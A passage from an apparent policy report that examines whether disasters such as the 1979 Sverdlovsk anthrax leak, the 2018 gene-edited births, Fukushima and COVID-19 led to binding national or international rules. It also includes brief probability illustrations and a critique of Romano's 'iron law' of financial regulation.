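Japan's lawmakers can be defended for dealing first with sarin, the weapon that had killed people, if deaths are a fair measure of the danger. Aum had money, trained scientists and several years, but its biological programme made nobody ill. Danzig and colleagues conclude that chemical weapons are probably easier for terrorists to obtain than biological ones.

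Past deaths are a poor guide to risk when attacks rarely succeed but can kill very large numbers of people. Suppose one kind of attack fails 19 times out of 20 and kills 10,000 people when it works, while another kills 13 people every time. The first kills 500 people per attempt on average, nearly 40 times as many as the second. Yet there is a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵) that its first five attempts all fail, in which case lawmakers would have seen deaths only from the second.

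Aum's many failed biological attacks are also less reassuring than their number suggests. Danzig's team counts at least 30 releases of botulinum or anthrax material, none of which worked. If these had been independent trials, Laplace's rule of succession would put the next release's chance of success at about 3 per cent (1/32). But Aum repeatedly used ineffective material, so it is more reasonable to count two failed programmes, one for each agent. The same rule then gives a third programme a one in four chance. Two cases are far too few for a forecast, but the gap between the estimates shows how little a long list of failures proves when they share a cause. In the summary reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011), Danzig and colleagues similarly call such failures "less a source of comfort than a warning". Aum's sarin attacks had also failed several times before Matsumoto.

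*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that after Aum's attacks, senior politicians and scholars in the United States predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. About 25 years later, none had happened on the scale they feared. Specialists have debated whether the attention to such weapons led the American government to underestimate conventional methods, such as the airliner hijackings that killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001.

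## The gene-edited births of 2018 and the rules that followed

When a scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in November 2018, Chinese guidelines forbade what he had done, but no criminal law mentioned it. Japan had a similar gap in 1994, when police found traces of sarin but making it was not yet a crime. The Chinese scandal involved only three children, and no illness in any of them has come to light, but China still changed its criminal law in about two years.

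### What He Jiankui did

He Jiankui, a biophysicist and entrepreneur at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to try to disable the gene *CCR5* in their embryos. HIV uses the protein this gene produces to enter immune cells. On 25 November 2018, He Jiankui announced on YouTube that one of the women had given birth to twin girls. A few days later he told a conference in Hong Kong that another woman was pregnant, and the third child was born in 2019.

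The children stood to gain almost nothing from the editing. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) points out that washing a father's sperm before fertilisation, which the team had also done, already protects a child from his HIV. Neither twin had the exact deletion the team wanted, and the editing had made unintended changes elsewhere in the girls' DNA. The consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine research. Chinese investigators found that the team had forged its ethics approval. It had also sent other people to take blood tests in place of the volunteers, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment.

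The scandal involved more than deceit. A person edited as an embryo can pass on the changes, including any mistakes, to children and grandchildren. The organisers of an international summit on gene editing had said in 2015 that it was too early to try this. Several scientists knew of the plan beforehand and did not stop it. The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, celebrated the births as a historic breakthrough, then deleted the story once the condemnation began. The Chinese authorities may have been reacting to the embarrassment as much as to the experiment.

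### The rules already in force

Many governments had banned heritable gene editing long before anyone could do it. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty, allows changes to the human genome only "for preventive, diagnostic, or therapeutic purpose" (quoted in Hildt's *Human Germline Interventions*, 2016). It also forbids any change that aims to alter the genes of descendants. Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022) reports that this ban binds 29 countries and that a long re-examination of the text had upheld it. China is not one of those countries. Germany never joined the convention but, like Canada and Australia, has its own ban, according to The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024).

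The American ban is a paragraph of about 100 words that Congress has added to its spending bills every year since 2015. It stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any proposal for a clinical study that uses edited embryos, and nobody can legally run such a study without the agency's permission. The ban lapses if Congress leaves the paragraph out. A House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill in 2019, six months after the twins' birth became public, but the full committee soon put it back.

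China's 2003 guidelines prohibited implanting a genetically modified embryo. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, note that He Jiankui blatantly violated them, but the violation carried no specific charge or sentence. Under many Chinese rules of this kind, the harshest penalty an offender could expect was a warning or an official notice of criticism.

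In October 2020, Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues published the fullest count of national rules, *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. They surveyed 106 countries and found that 96 had policies relevant to editing human embryos. Seventy prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five more prohibited it with possible exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*. Rules on laboratory research were much looser. Eleven countries allowed editing embryos that would never be used to start a pregnancy, 23 prohibited it, and most had no policy.

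The figure of 75 countries overstates how many had a binding rule, because it includes guidelines and codes as well as laws. China's guideline, for example, clearly stated a ban in 2018 but set no penalty that prosecutors could use. The survey does show that He Jiankui broke a norm already shared by most governments that had a position.

### How China filled the gap

On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received lesser sentences. The charge was practising medicine without a licence, so it would have been harder to prosecute a licensed doctor who had done the same thing.

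China then changed its law twice. In May 2020 it adopted a Civil Code whose Article 1009 requires anyone doing medical or scientific work on human genes or embryos to obey the law, respect ethical principles, and avoid harming health or the public interest. In December 2020 legislators made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. Offenders could face ten years in Britain and 20 in France for similar conduct, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*.

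The new offence took effect on 1 March 2021, two years and three months after the announcement. The governance lag was almost six years if measured from April 2015, when scientists in Guangzhou published the first experiment on editing human embryos. They used embryos that could not develop into a baby, and their results showed how often the editing tool missed its target.

China could act quickly partly because it had suitable bills in progress. Legislators were compiling the country's first civil code when the scandal broke, and the new crime was one item in a broad revision of the criminal law. They also had no industry to negotiate with, since no Chinese clinic was openly selling embryo editing to prospective parents.

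The wider rules took effect only on 1 May 2026, more than seven years after the births. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* describes draft regulations on new biomedical technologies that China circulated in 2019. The final version, the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), bars clinical research on any technique that the law prohibits or that raises major ethical issues. It also addresses the forged approval by requiring hospitals to send the opinions of their ethics and scientific committees to the national health department. The department publishes details of the study and must stop the research if it finds major risks.

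Fading interest alone does not explain the delay. Zou and colleagues counted fewer than ten Chinese journal articles on the ethics and regulation of human gene editing in 2015, 205 in 2019 and more than 150 in 2023. Specialists kept writing about the problem for years after China had punished the offender and outlawed his act, but by then legislators had less reason to hurry.

China has not permanently ruled out heritable editing. Ethics guidelines issued in July 2024 call any clinical research on it "irresponsible and not allowed" at present, but say the government could consider allowing such research once heritable editing is safe and has broad public support. Zou and colleagues think these guidelines are friendlier in tone to innovation than earlier policies. The 2026 regulation defines clinical research to include implanting manipulated embryos, and it requires hospitals to keep records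 permanently when a study affects offspring. If China lifted its ban, it would already have a procedure for approving trials.

### Three international responses, none of them binding

| Response | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Call for a moratorium in *Nature* | March 2019 | None |
| Report of an international commission of scientific academies | September 2020 | None |
| WHO governance framework | July 2021 | None |
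| Chinese criminal offence | In force March 2021 | Up to seven years in prison |
| Chinese regulation on clinical research | In force May 2026 | Binding on hospitals and researchers |
| Japanese statute | Passed July 2026 | Up to ten years in prison |

The call for a moratorium came from 18 scientists and ethicists in seven countries, including Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing. They wanted governments to agree not to approve any pregnancy with an edited embryo "unless certain conditions are met", as quoted in BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*, but they did not ask for a permanent ban. Other stem cell scientists opposed the moratorium.

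The commission, convened by the American science and medicine academies and Britain's Royal Society, made 11 recommendations on how a country might move heritable genome editing from research to clinical use. The WHO's committee proposed ethical principles and ways to oversee research, including a confidential channel for reporting rogue experiments. Such a channel might have helped in 2018, when people outside the team knew of the plan in advance. But no government had to adopt any of these proposals.

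Some of the conditions for a treaty were in place. Nobody doubted who was responsible, because He Jiankui had announced the births himself. The WHO could have hosted talks, and negotiators could have copied the text of the Oviedo Convention. The Center for Genetics and Society thought that with so many national bans a global agreement "could be within reach". The center campaigns for limits on the technology, and its staff helped write the Baylis survey.

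But the births harmed no other country. Fallout from Chernobyl crossed Europe within days, while an edited gene can spread only when the children have children of their own. A government that already had a ban could also feel it had dealt with the matter at home, and China's prosecution made the case look closed.

Governments and scientists also agreed less than the number of bans suggests. Nearly all opposed heritable editing in 2018, but many wanted to keep open the option of using it as a treatment in the future. The organisers of the Hong Kong conference called it too risky but said it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards trials. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". The Center for Genetics and Society complains in *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for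 Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* that the commission's report mentioned the Oviedo Convention only in a footnote. A treaty would have had to settle how long the ban should last and who could lift it. Rosemann, Balen and colleagues (2019) regard differences in values and health care between countries as a central problem for international rules in *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*.

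This second obstacle was probably larger. Fear of cross-border harm might have pushed governments to compromise, but a permanent ban would still have required some of them to give up a treatment they hoped to offer one day.

National controls stopped at least one imitator. In June 2019 the Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov said he planned to edit the same gene in embryos from women with HIV who did not respond to medication. By July he was more interested in preventing inherited deafness, as *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* recounts. The Russian authorities never approved the work, and he did not go ahead. But Rebrikov had made his plans public and waited for permission, unlike He Jiankui, who had worked in secret.

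### Companies and new laws in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, company founders were the people most likely to repeat the experiment. NPR (2025) reported in August that the entrepreneur Cathy Tie was the first to publicly announce a company that would try to create gene-edited babies. She wanted to do it "in the light". The company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), two more start-ups, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, had similar aims, and the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had invested in Preventive.

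Newer gene-editing tools can change single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, which reduces errors. In June 2026 a laboratory at Columbia University reported using one such tool, base editing, on human embryos. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, called the work exciting and asked for a temporary moratorium on using such embryos to make babies.

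An edit may reach only some of an embryo's cells, which is a serious problem because a clinic can safely remove and test just a few. An embryo may therefore pass the test and still carry errors elsewhere. Forecasts of when the technique will be ready differ widely. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, California, the biologist Max Berry said that with enough money someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three societies representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy estimated that the necessary safety research alone would take much more than a decade.

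In May 2025 those societies called for a ten-year international moratorium (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). They repeated the call that November, citing commercial efforts to normalise the practice, and asked for "enforceable global governance" (ISCT, 2025, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*). In 2026, Smith and Hunt argued in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* that there was little medical need for it. Two bioethicists writing in the medical journal *JAMA* that year asked for credible international oversight (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, 2026). By December 2026 none of these appeals had led to a treaty.

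Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease don't need embryo editing, because they can test their embryos and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year are to couples whose embryos would all be affected. Thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa may be certain to pass on sickle cell disease, but investors who want a large market in rich countries have a reason to look beyond rare diseases. Bootstrap Bio already advertises the prospect of smarter and taller children.

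South Africa seemed to move towards permitting heritable editing. In May 2024 its health department published research ethics guidelines that Zou and colleagues describe as more encouraging in tone than elsewhere. Critics read the guidelines as making South Africa the first country to allow heritable editing in principle. Lawyers disagree about whether the country's health statute, which guidelines cannot override, forbids it.

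On 17 July 2026 Japan's parliament banned implanting edited embryos in people or animals, with penalties of up to ten years in prison, a fine of 10 million yen, or both. The law also covers embryos made from eggs or sperm grown from stem cells, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Basic research remains legal, but scientists must submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days before starting.

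### Whether the shock closed the gap

Until July 2026, Japan had the same legal gap that He Jiankui had exposed in China. Its guidelines prohibited implanting edited embryos but set no penalty for doing so, according to JST, the Japanese government's science and technology agency. China closed its gap just over two years after the news broke in November 2018, while Japan's parliament took more than seven and a half years. The shock therefore led to a quick criminal ban only in the country where the births had taken place.

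The 2018 case also drew attention to one kind of offender, a scientist who deceived his volunteers and forged his paperwork. A company that publishes its plans, hires ethics advisers and moves to a country without a ban poses a different problem. Bootstrap Bio's co-founder has talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, though neither company has announced a pregnancy.

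National bans offer limited protection, because a company that wants to open a gene-editing clinic needs only one country willing to host it. In the Baylis survey, 31 countries had no clear ban, and the survey left out almost 90 others. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 countries would consider hosting a clinic and that each has a 2 per cent chance of allowing one in a given year. The chance that at least one allows it is 45 per cent (1 − 0.98³⁰). If half of those countries pass bans, the chance falls only to 26 per cent.

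A treaty would not bind a country that refused to join, but it could require members to prosecute their own citizens for what they do abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention already does this. For now, an American founder who stays in the United States faces a ban that Congress has to renew every year, and according to Undark, people at the Berkeley meeting were already talking about removing it.

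## Major shocks that produced no binding international rule

The gene-edited births of 2018 led to national laws but no treaty, and the same is true of much deadlier events. In some cases governments already had a draft treaty or amendment when the shock came, or wrote one soon afterwards, but did not adopt it.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 maintenance staff at Compound 19, a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, failed to replace a filter on a vent, and anthrax spores drifted over the south of the city. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, report at least 68 deaths, slightly more than some other counts.

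The Biological Weapons Convention was then four years old. A member that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the convention's first review conference, in March 1980, Sweden proposed an amendment to create a standing committee that could establish the facts. The Soviet Union opposed the amendment, and it was not adopted. The United States asked the Soviet government about Sverdlovsk during the same conference, but had little evidence to show other delegations.

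The first public report of the leak appeared in October 1979, in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts then re-examined satellite images from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks near Compound 19. The Soviet government continued to blame tainted meat and kept investigators out of the city. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against germ weapons, to review the evidence. He was sceptical of the agency's explanation. An American professor who had lived in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. As late as 1989, Meselson told the Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet account.

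In February 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party in 1979, privately told President Bush that the Americans had been right. Meselson took a team to the city that June and again in 1993. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, mapped where the victims had lived and worked and found that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

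In 1994, 15 years after the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to negotiate a binding protocol on inspections. The leak may have had some effect on that decision. Yeltsin's admission that the Soviet military had caused it, and the discovery of Iraq's germ weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War, both showed that members could cheat undetected.

### The anthrax letters and the inspection protocol

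The protocol was nearly ready when the next anthrax shock came. In April 2001 the chairman of the talks presented a compromise text. According to Tucker's *The Fifth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC)*, the text required states to declare the facilities most easily converted to weapons work. Inspectors would visit some at random to check the declarations, and could investigate allegations that a state was making or using germ weapons.

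*The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims) records that speakers for over 50 of the roughly 55 states in the negotiations backed the draft BWC protocol on 23 and 24 July. The next day the United States rejected the draft and ruled out supporting an amended version. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* (Whitehair and Brugger) reports that an American review had found 37 problems. The American ambassador argued that inspectors would have almost no chance of catching a cheat, who could work at an undeclared site, and that they could expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. Other governments may have found the draft easier to support because reporters had been predicting an American refusal since April.

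In September 2001, eight weeks after the United States rejected a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, somebody began posting anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The convention's members met in Geneva that November, with the attacks still in the news and the sender unknown. John Bolton, the head of the American delegation, told them that the protocol was "dead, and is not going to be resurrected". He proposed that states pass their own laws against germ weapons and restrict access to dangerous microbes. *International Criminal Law and Sanctions to Reinforce the BWC*, published in the *Bulletin* of a Harvard–Sussex research programme, described these as mostly old ideas that involved no binding treaty commitment. On the last afternoon, the United States demanded that the conference end the mandate for the protocol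 talks. Other delegations refused, and the chairman suspended the meeting for a year.

The American government had objected that inspections would not work, and the anthrax letters gave it no reason to change its mind. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Random visits to declared facilities would hardly have stopped one employee with legitimate access to anthrax. The 2002 American law on possessing dangerous pathogens fit this hazard better.

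Nothing has replaced the protocol. A working group has been discussing ways to strengthen the convention since 2023 and decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had provisionally agreed 90.6 per cent of the text of their final report by the second day of their August session. But Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), delegates also disagreed about export controls and had only five days of negotiation left. Those days are 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference follows in 2027.

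Under a consensus rule, agreement can easily fail even when nearly everyone wants it. If each of 100 delegations independently had a 2 per cent chance of blocking a text, the text would have a 13 per cent chance of passing (0.98¹⁰⁰). A shock that cut each delegation's chance of blocking to 0.5 per cent would raise the chance of passing to 61 per cent, but a government that had already decided to refuse could still block the text.

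### Fukushima and the failed amendment

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people left their homes. Regulators gave the accident the same top severity rating as Chernobyl.

Governments already had a treaty they could strengthen, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. It sets general duties for countries with nuclear power plants but few specific standards. In 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required new plants to be designed so that even a severe accident would not contaminate the surrounding land for years. Owners of existing plants would have had to work towards the same objective.

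The requirement for existing plants drew most of the opposition. The United States had about 100 reactors, most of them decades old, and expensive changes might have forced some to close. Russia also opposed the amendment. Opponents added that three quarters of the convention's members would have to ratify it, which could take many years and leave countries under different rules in the meantime.

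In February 2015 a diplomatic conference instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not binding. The declaration sets a similar objective for new plants, but asks owners of existing plants only for improvements that are "reasonably practicable" or achievable.

The European Union had already made a similar objective binding on its members in July 2014 by amending its nuclear safety directive, so the standard was technically possible. The EU could act because one of its institutions could adopt binding rules without ratification by each national parliament.

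The conventions adopted in 1986 after Chernobyl only required states to warn and help one another, while the Swiss amendment proposed after Fukushima could have required owners to rebuild parts of working power plants. Fukushima also did much less damage to other countries than Chernobyl had done to Europe, because the wind carried most of the fallout over the Pacific.

### Bhopal, a partial case

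On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The American company Union Carbide owned a majority of the business that ran the plant. Thousands of people died within days, and many more suffered lasting injuries.

National laws followed. India passed a general environmental law in 1986, tightened its factory law in 1987 to cover hazardous processes, and in 1991 required companies handling dangerous substances to carry insurance to compensate victims. The United States passed its law on planning for chemical emergencies in 1986.

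The international response was slower and weaker. In 1993 the International Labour Organization adopted a convention that requires employers to identify major hazards, write safety reports and prepare emergency plans. It is binding, but only about 20 countries have ratified it. India did so in 2008, and the United States has not. A 1992 European convention on industrial accidents has about twice as many members, but it deals with accidents that affect other countries. The European convention also owed at least as much to a 1986 warehouse fire near Basel, which poisoned the Rhine all the way to the Netherlands.

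The Bhopal gas leak killed thousands of people in one city. Governments treated factory safety as a domestic matter unless the pollution crossed a border, even when a foreign company owned the factory. Pollution from the fire near Basel did cross borders, and it killed fish in several countries.

### Satellites and debris

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile. The test left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, at an altitude where they can stay in orbit for decades. In February 2009 a dead Russian satellite, Kosmos 2251, hit a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, at more than 11 kilometres a second. The collision produced about 2,000 more trackable pieces. Even a small piece can destroy a satellite at such speeds, and each collision creates debris that can cause further collisions.

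Russia and China proposed a treaty in 2008 against placing weapons in space. The treaty would not have stopped a test like China's, because it did not ban developing ground-launched missiles. The United States objected to that omission and to the lack of any way to check compliance. The European Union drafted a voluntary code of conduct instead, but negotiations on it collapsed in 2015, when Russia, China and others argued that the talks should be held under a UN mandate.

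India destroyed a satellite in a weapons test in 2019. Russia did the same in November 2021, forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. In 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out such tests, and that December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on other states to do the same. Russia and China voted against the resolution, which is not binding. By then, the United States, Russia, China and India had all shown that they could destroy a satellite.

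The 2009 satellite collision involved no weapon and was easier to discuss, but nobody was clearly to blame. Under the 1972 treaty on liability for space objects, a state pays for damage in orbit only if it or its people were at fault, and neither operator had a clear duty to move its satellite. The UN's guidelines on limiting debris remained voluntary. The closest thing to a binding response was again a national rule. In 2022 the American communications regulator required companies it licenses to remove satellites from low orbits within five years of ending their missions, replacing an earlier guideline of 25 years.

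### SARS, Ebola and COVID-19

Epidemics have a better record, because SARS led to a binding rule. The disease appeared in southern China in November 2002, and the authorities there played it down for months. It infected about 8,000 people in more than two dozen countries and killed nearly 800. The International Health Regulations then in force required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In May 2005 the WHO adopted new regulations, which require a country to report any event that may be an international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. They also let the WHO act on reports from other sources if a government does not report an event.

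In 1995, seven years before SARS, the WHO had decided to revise the International Health Regulations, so governments had earlier work to build on. The legal route was also unusually easy, because under the WHO's constitution, regulations bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline, without ratification. The revised regulations took effect in June 2007.

The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in late 2013 killed more than 11,000 people, over ten times as many as SARS, but no new binding rule followed. The WHO set up an emergencies programme and a fund for rapid responses. Its reviewers advised governments to implement the existing regulations instead of amending them. Many governments had not built the laboratories and surveillance systems that the regulations required, and dozens had restricted travel or trade more than the WHO recommended, problems that new rules would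 not have solved.

COVID-19 led to amendments to the International Health Regulations and to a separate treaty. The amendments created a new "pandemic emergency" category and took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them, using the same legal route as the 2005 regulations. The treaty has been much slower. Governments set up a negotiating body in December 2021 and needed 13 formal rounds to finish a text in April 2025 (IISD, 2025). In the committee vote that May, 124 countries supported the Pandemic Agreement, none opposed it and 11 abstained (Medicines Law & Policy, *World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement*, 2025). The United States did not take part. Its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the assembly in a video that the agreement would "lock in all of the dysfunction" of the WHO's pandemic response (UN Geneva, 2025).

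Negotiators of the WHO Pandemic Agreement left the hardest question, how to share samples and the products made from them, to an annex. Countries where a new disease appears would quickly share samples and genetic data, and companies that used them would give the WHO a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. Governments cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect (PAHO 2025).

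The annex missed its first deadline, the May 2026 assembly. When a new round of talks opened in September, nearly all the regional groups that spoke wanted binding contracts with drug companies (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). African governments proposed that samples and data stay with countries or regions, and that companies sign contracts before using them. Pakistan responded to the argument that companies can find genetic sequences elsewhere by saying that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The European Union, which has a large drug industry, insists that technology sharing by companies be voluntary.

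WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), dated 13 November, gives May 2027 as the new target for finishing the annex. As of December 2026, the Pandemic Agreement has been adopted but cannot open for signature until the annex is finished, so it binds nobody. Even if governments meet the target, the agreement will open for signature more than seven years after WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency.

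### Whether COVID-19 was a focusing event at all

DeLeo and colleagues argue that researchers should not have expected COVID-19 to work like an oil spill or an earthquake. It unfolded over weeks and then years, experts had long expected a pandemic, the harm was not concentrated in one place, and the public and policymakers did not discover the problem all at once. Pandemics usually reach the policy agenda through indicators such as rising case counts, but DeLeo and colleagues accept that the line between pandemics and sudden disasters is blurred. They think the 2009 swine flu and the 2014 Ebola epidemic escalated fast enough to resemble sudden disasters.

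The argument is sound under the definition of a focusing event, but it does not explain why the treaty stalled. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 had a profound effect on newspapers and Congress, so the treaty did not stall for lack of attention. Ebola fitted the definition better than COVID-19 but led to less international law.

COVID-19 may also have weakened the effect of later shocks. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a study whose abstract circulated in May 2026, compares 18 hurricanes: six before the pandemic, six during it and six after. Using a year of Google search data for each hurricane, the researchers found that public attention fell significantly during the pandemic and stayed lower afterwards. They think the volume of information and misinformation, together with political polarisation, made people harder to reach with stories about disasters.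 Unlike DeLeo and colleagues, they call COVID-19 a prime example of a focusing event.

With only eighteen storms in the sample, one exceptionally destructive hurricane could change a group's average considerably. People's search habits also changed over the same years for reasons unrelated to COVID-19. Because the study measures searches rather than laws, it is at most evidence about the first step between a shock and a rule.

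### What stopped the rules, and whether a larger shock would have helped

| Shock | Binding proposal or rule | Main obstacle | Would a larger shock have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Committee to investigate suspected breaches | Concealment, then disputed attribution | Probably, if it was too large to hide |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Convention on industrial accidents, thinly ratified | Harm within one state | Only if it had crossed a border |
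| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Inspection protocol | American opposition | Doubtful |
| Satellite tests and collision, 2007–2021 | Treaty on weapons in space | Rival military interests | Only if the main powers had suffered |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Safety standard for new and old reactors | Cost to the United States and Russia | Possibly, if fallout had spread more widely |
| Ebola, 2014 | None of note | Poor compliance with existing rules | Probably not |
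| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement and its annex | Polarisation and a dispute over benefits | Probably not |

A larger disaster is more likely to overcome concealment than the other obstacles. The Soviet government could hide 68 deaths from the anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, a closed city. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, which also made the leak easier to contain and deny. The government could not hide the Chernobyl disaster once fallout had reached Sweden, and China's authorities could not keep SARS secret once travellers had carried it abroad.

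A larger shock does not settle a dispute over who was responsible, and may make it harder to settle, because a government has more to lose by admitting responsibility for a million deaths than for the 68 at Sverdlovsk. Meselson changed his mind about the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak after he got access to autopsy evidence and could map the victims. Governments could adopt the Pandemic Agreement without settling how COVID-19 began, but a rule on laboratory safety would probably need an answer.

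When one state suffers nearly all the harm from a disaster, more harm within that state is less likely to lead to an international rule than harm to other states. Chernobyl killed about 30 people in its first months, far fewer than the thousands killed at Bhopal, but it contaminated farmland across Europe. If twice as many people had died in Bhopal, the result would probably have been stricter Indian laws and more compensation, not a widely ratified treaty.

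A shock can overcome a great power's opposition if it changes what that power wants. The Cuban missile crisis frightened the two governments whose consent mattered. The nearest equivalent in space would be a chain of collisions that destroyed American, Russian and Chinese satellites. But a larger shock can push a government towards force. After the anthrax letters, the American government cited Iraq's supposed germ weapons as one reason to invade the country in 2003. A deadlier attack might have strengthened the case for war more than the case for inspections.

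COVID-19 is the hardest test of whether a very large shock can overcome polarisation, and so far it has not done so. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that the dispute over pathogens could derail the pandemic agreement. In September the United States objected even to a non-binding UN declaration on pandemics, partly over what it called "divisive ideologies", and Italy complained about threats to national sovereignty (Fletcher, 2026, *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*). The General Assembly later adopted the declaration.

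Much of the fight over the annex, though, is an ordinary dispute about who gets what. Poorer countries remember waiting for vaccines in 2021 and want a guarantee before they share samples, while richer ones want to protect the companies that develop the drugs. A deadlier pandemic would make samples and vaccines more valuable, so each side would have more reason to reach a deal but also to hold out for better terms.

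## How often binding rules followed disasters

The claim that governments act only after a disaster is about the share of binding rules that followed a shock. Predicting whether the next disaster will produce a law requires a different figure, the share of shocks that led to a binding rule. Arguments about disasters and law often confuse the two. Suppose a country has 25 rules on dangerous technologies, 20 of which followed shocks. If it went through 100 shocks in that time and 20 of them led to those rules, then 80 per cent of its rules followed a shock, but only 20 per cent of its shocks led to a rule.

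Neither number shows that shocks make rules more likely. If the same country's history were divided into 125 equal periods, 100 with a shock and 25 without, it might have adopted 20 rules in the periods with a shock and five in the others. The rate would then be 20 per cent in both groups, and 80 per cent of the rules would have followed a shock only because 80 per cent of the periods had one. A study can rule this out only if it also counts the rules adopted in periods without a shock.

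### Financial crises and banking laws

Finance is one field where researchers have counted how often binding rules followed crises. Banks are not a dangerous technology, but the US Congress legislates on both, and financial crises have fairly clear beginnings and ends.

The legal scholar Roberta Romano holds that Congress never lets a financial crisis pass without a law, which she calls the "iron law of financial regulation". *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano, 2024) covers three crises, with dates taken from economists (1929–33, 1984–91 and 2007–10), and the 25 laws on a federal agency's list of important banking laws that dealt specifically with banks. Romano classed a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a crisis or within two years of its end. All three crises led to at least one law, but only 10 of the 25 laws (40 per cent)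 were crisis-driven.

By her dates, crisis periods take up 21 of the 84 years from 1927 through 2010. Congress passed ten laws in those years and 15 in the other 63, so it passed laws at about twice the rate in crisis periods. At the slower rate, it would still have passed about five laws during them. On this estimate, the crises account for only about five of the 25 laws, half as many as the classification suggests.

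The finding that every crisis led to a law is also less impressive than it sounds. With the two extra years, each crisis period lasts six to ten years. If crises had no effect and laws arrived at random at the slower rate, there would still be a 56 per cent chance that all three periods contained at least one law.

In one statistical test, Romano found that the years with crisis-driven laws cluster more than chance would predict. Some clustering is inevitable, though, because a law counts as crisis-driven only if it falls within one of three periods. Romano avoided this problem in a second model by pooling all 25 laws, and again found that Congress was significantly more likely to pass an important banking law in a crisis year. Crisis-driven laws also contained more regulation than the others, Romano found, a difference that a simple count of laws does not capture.

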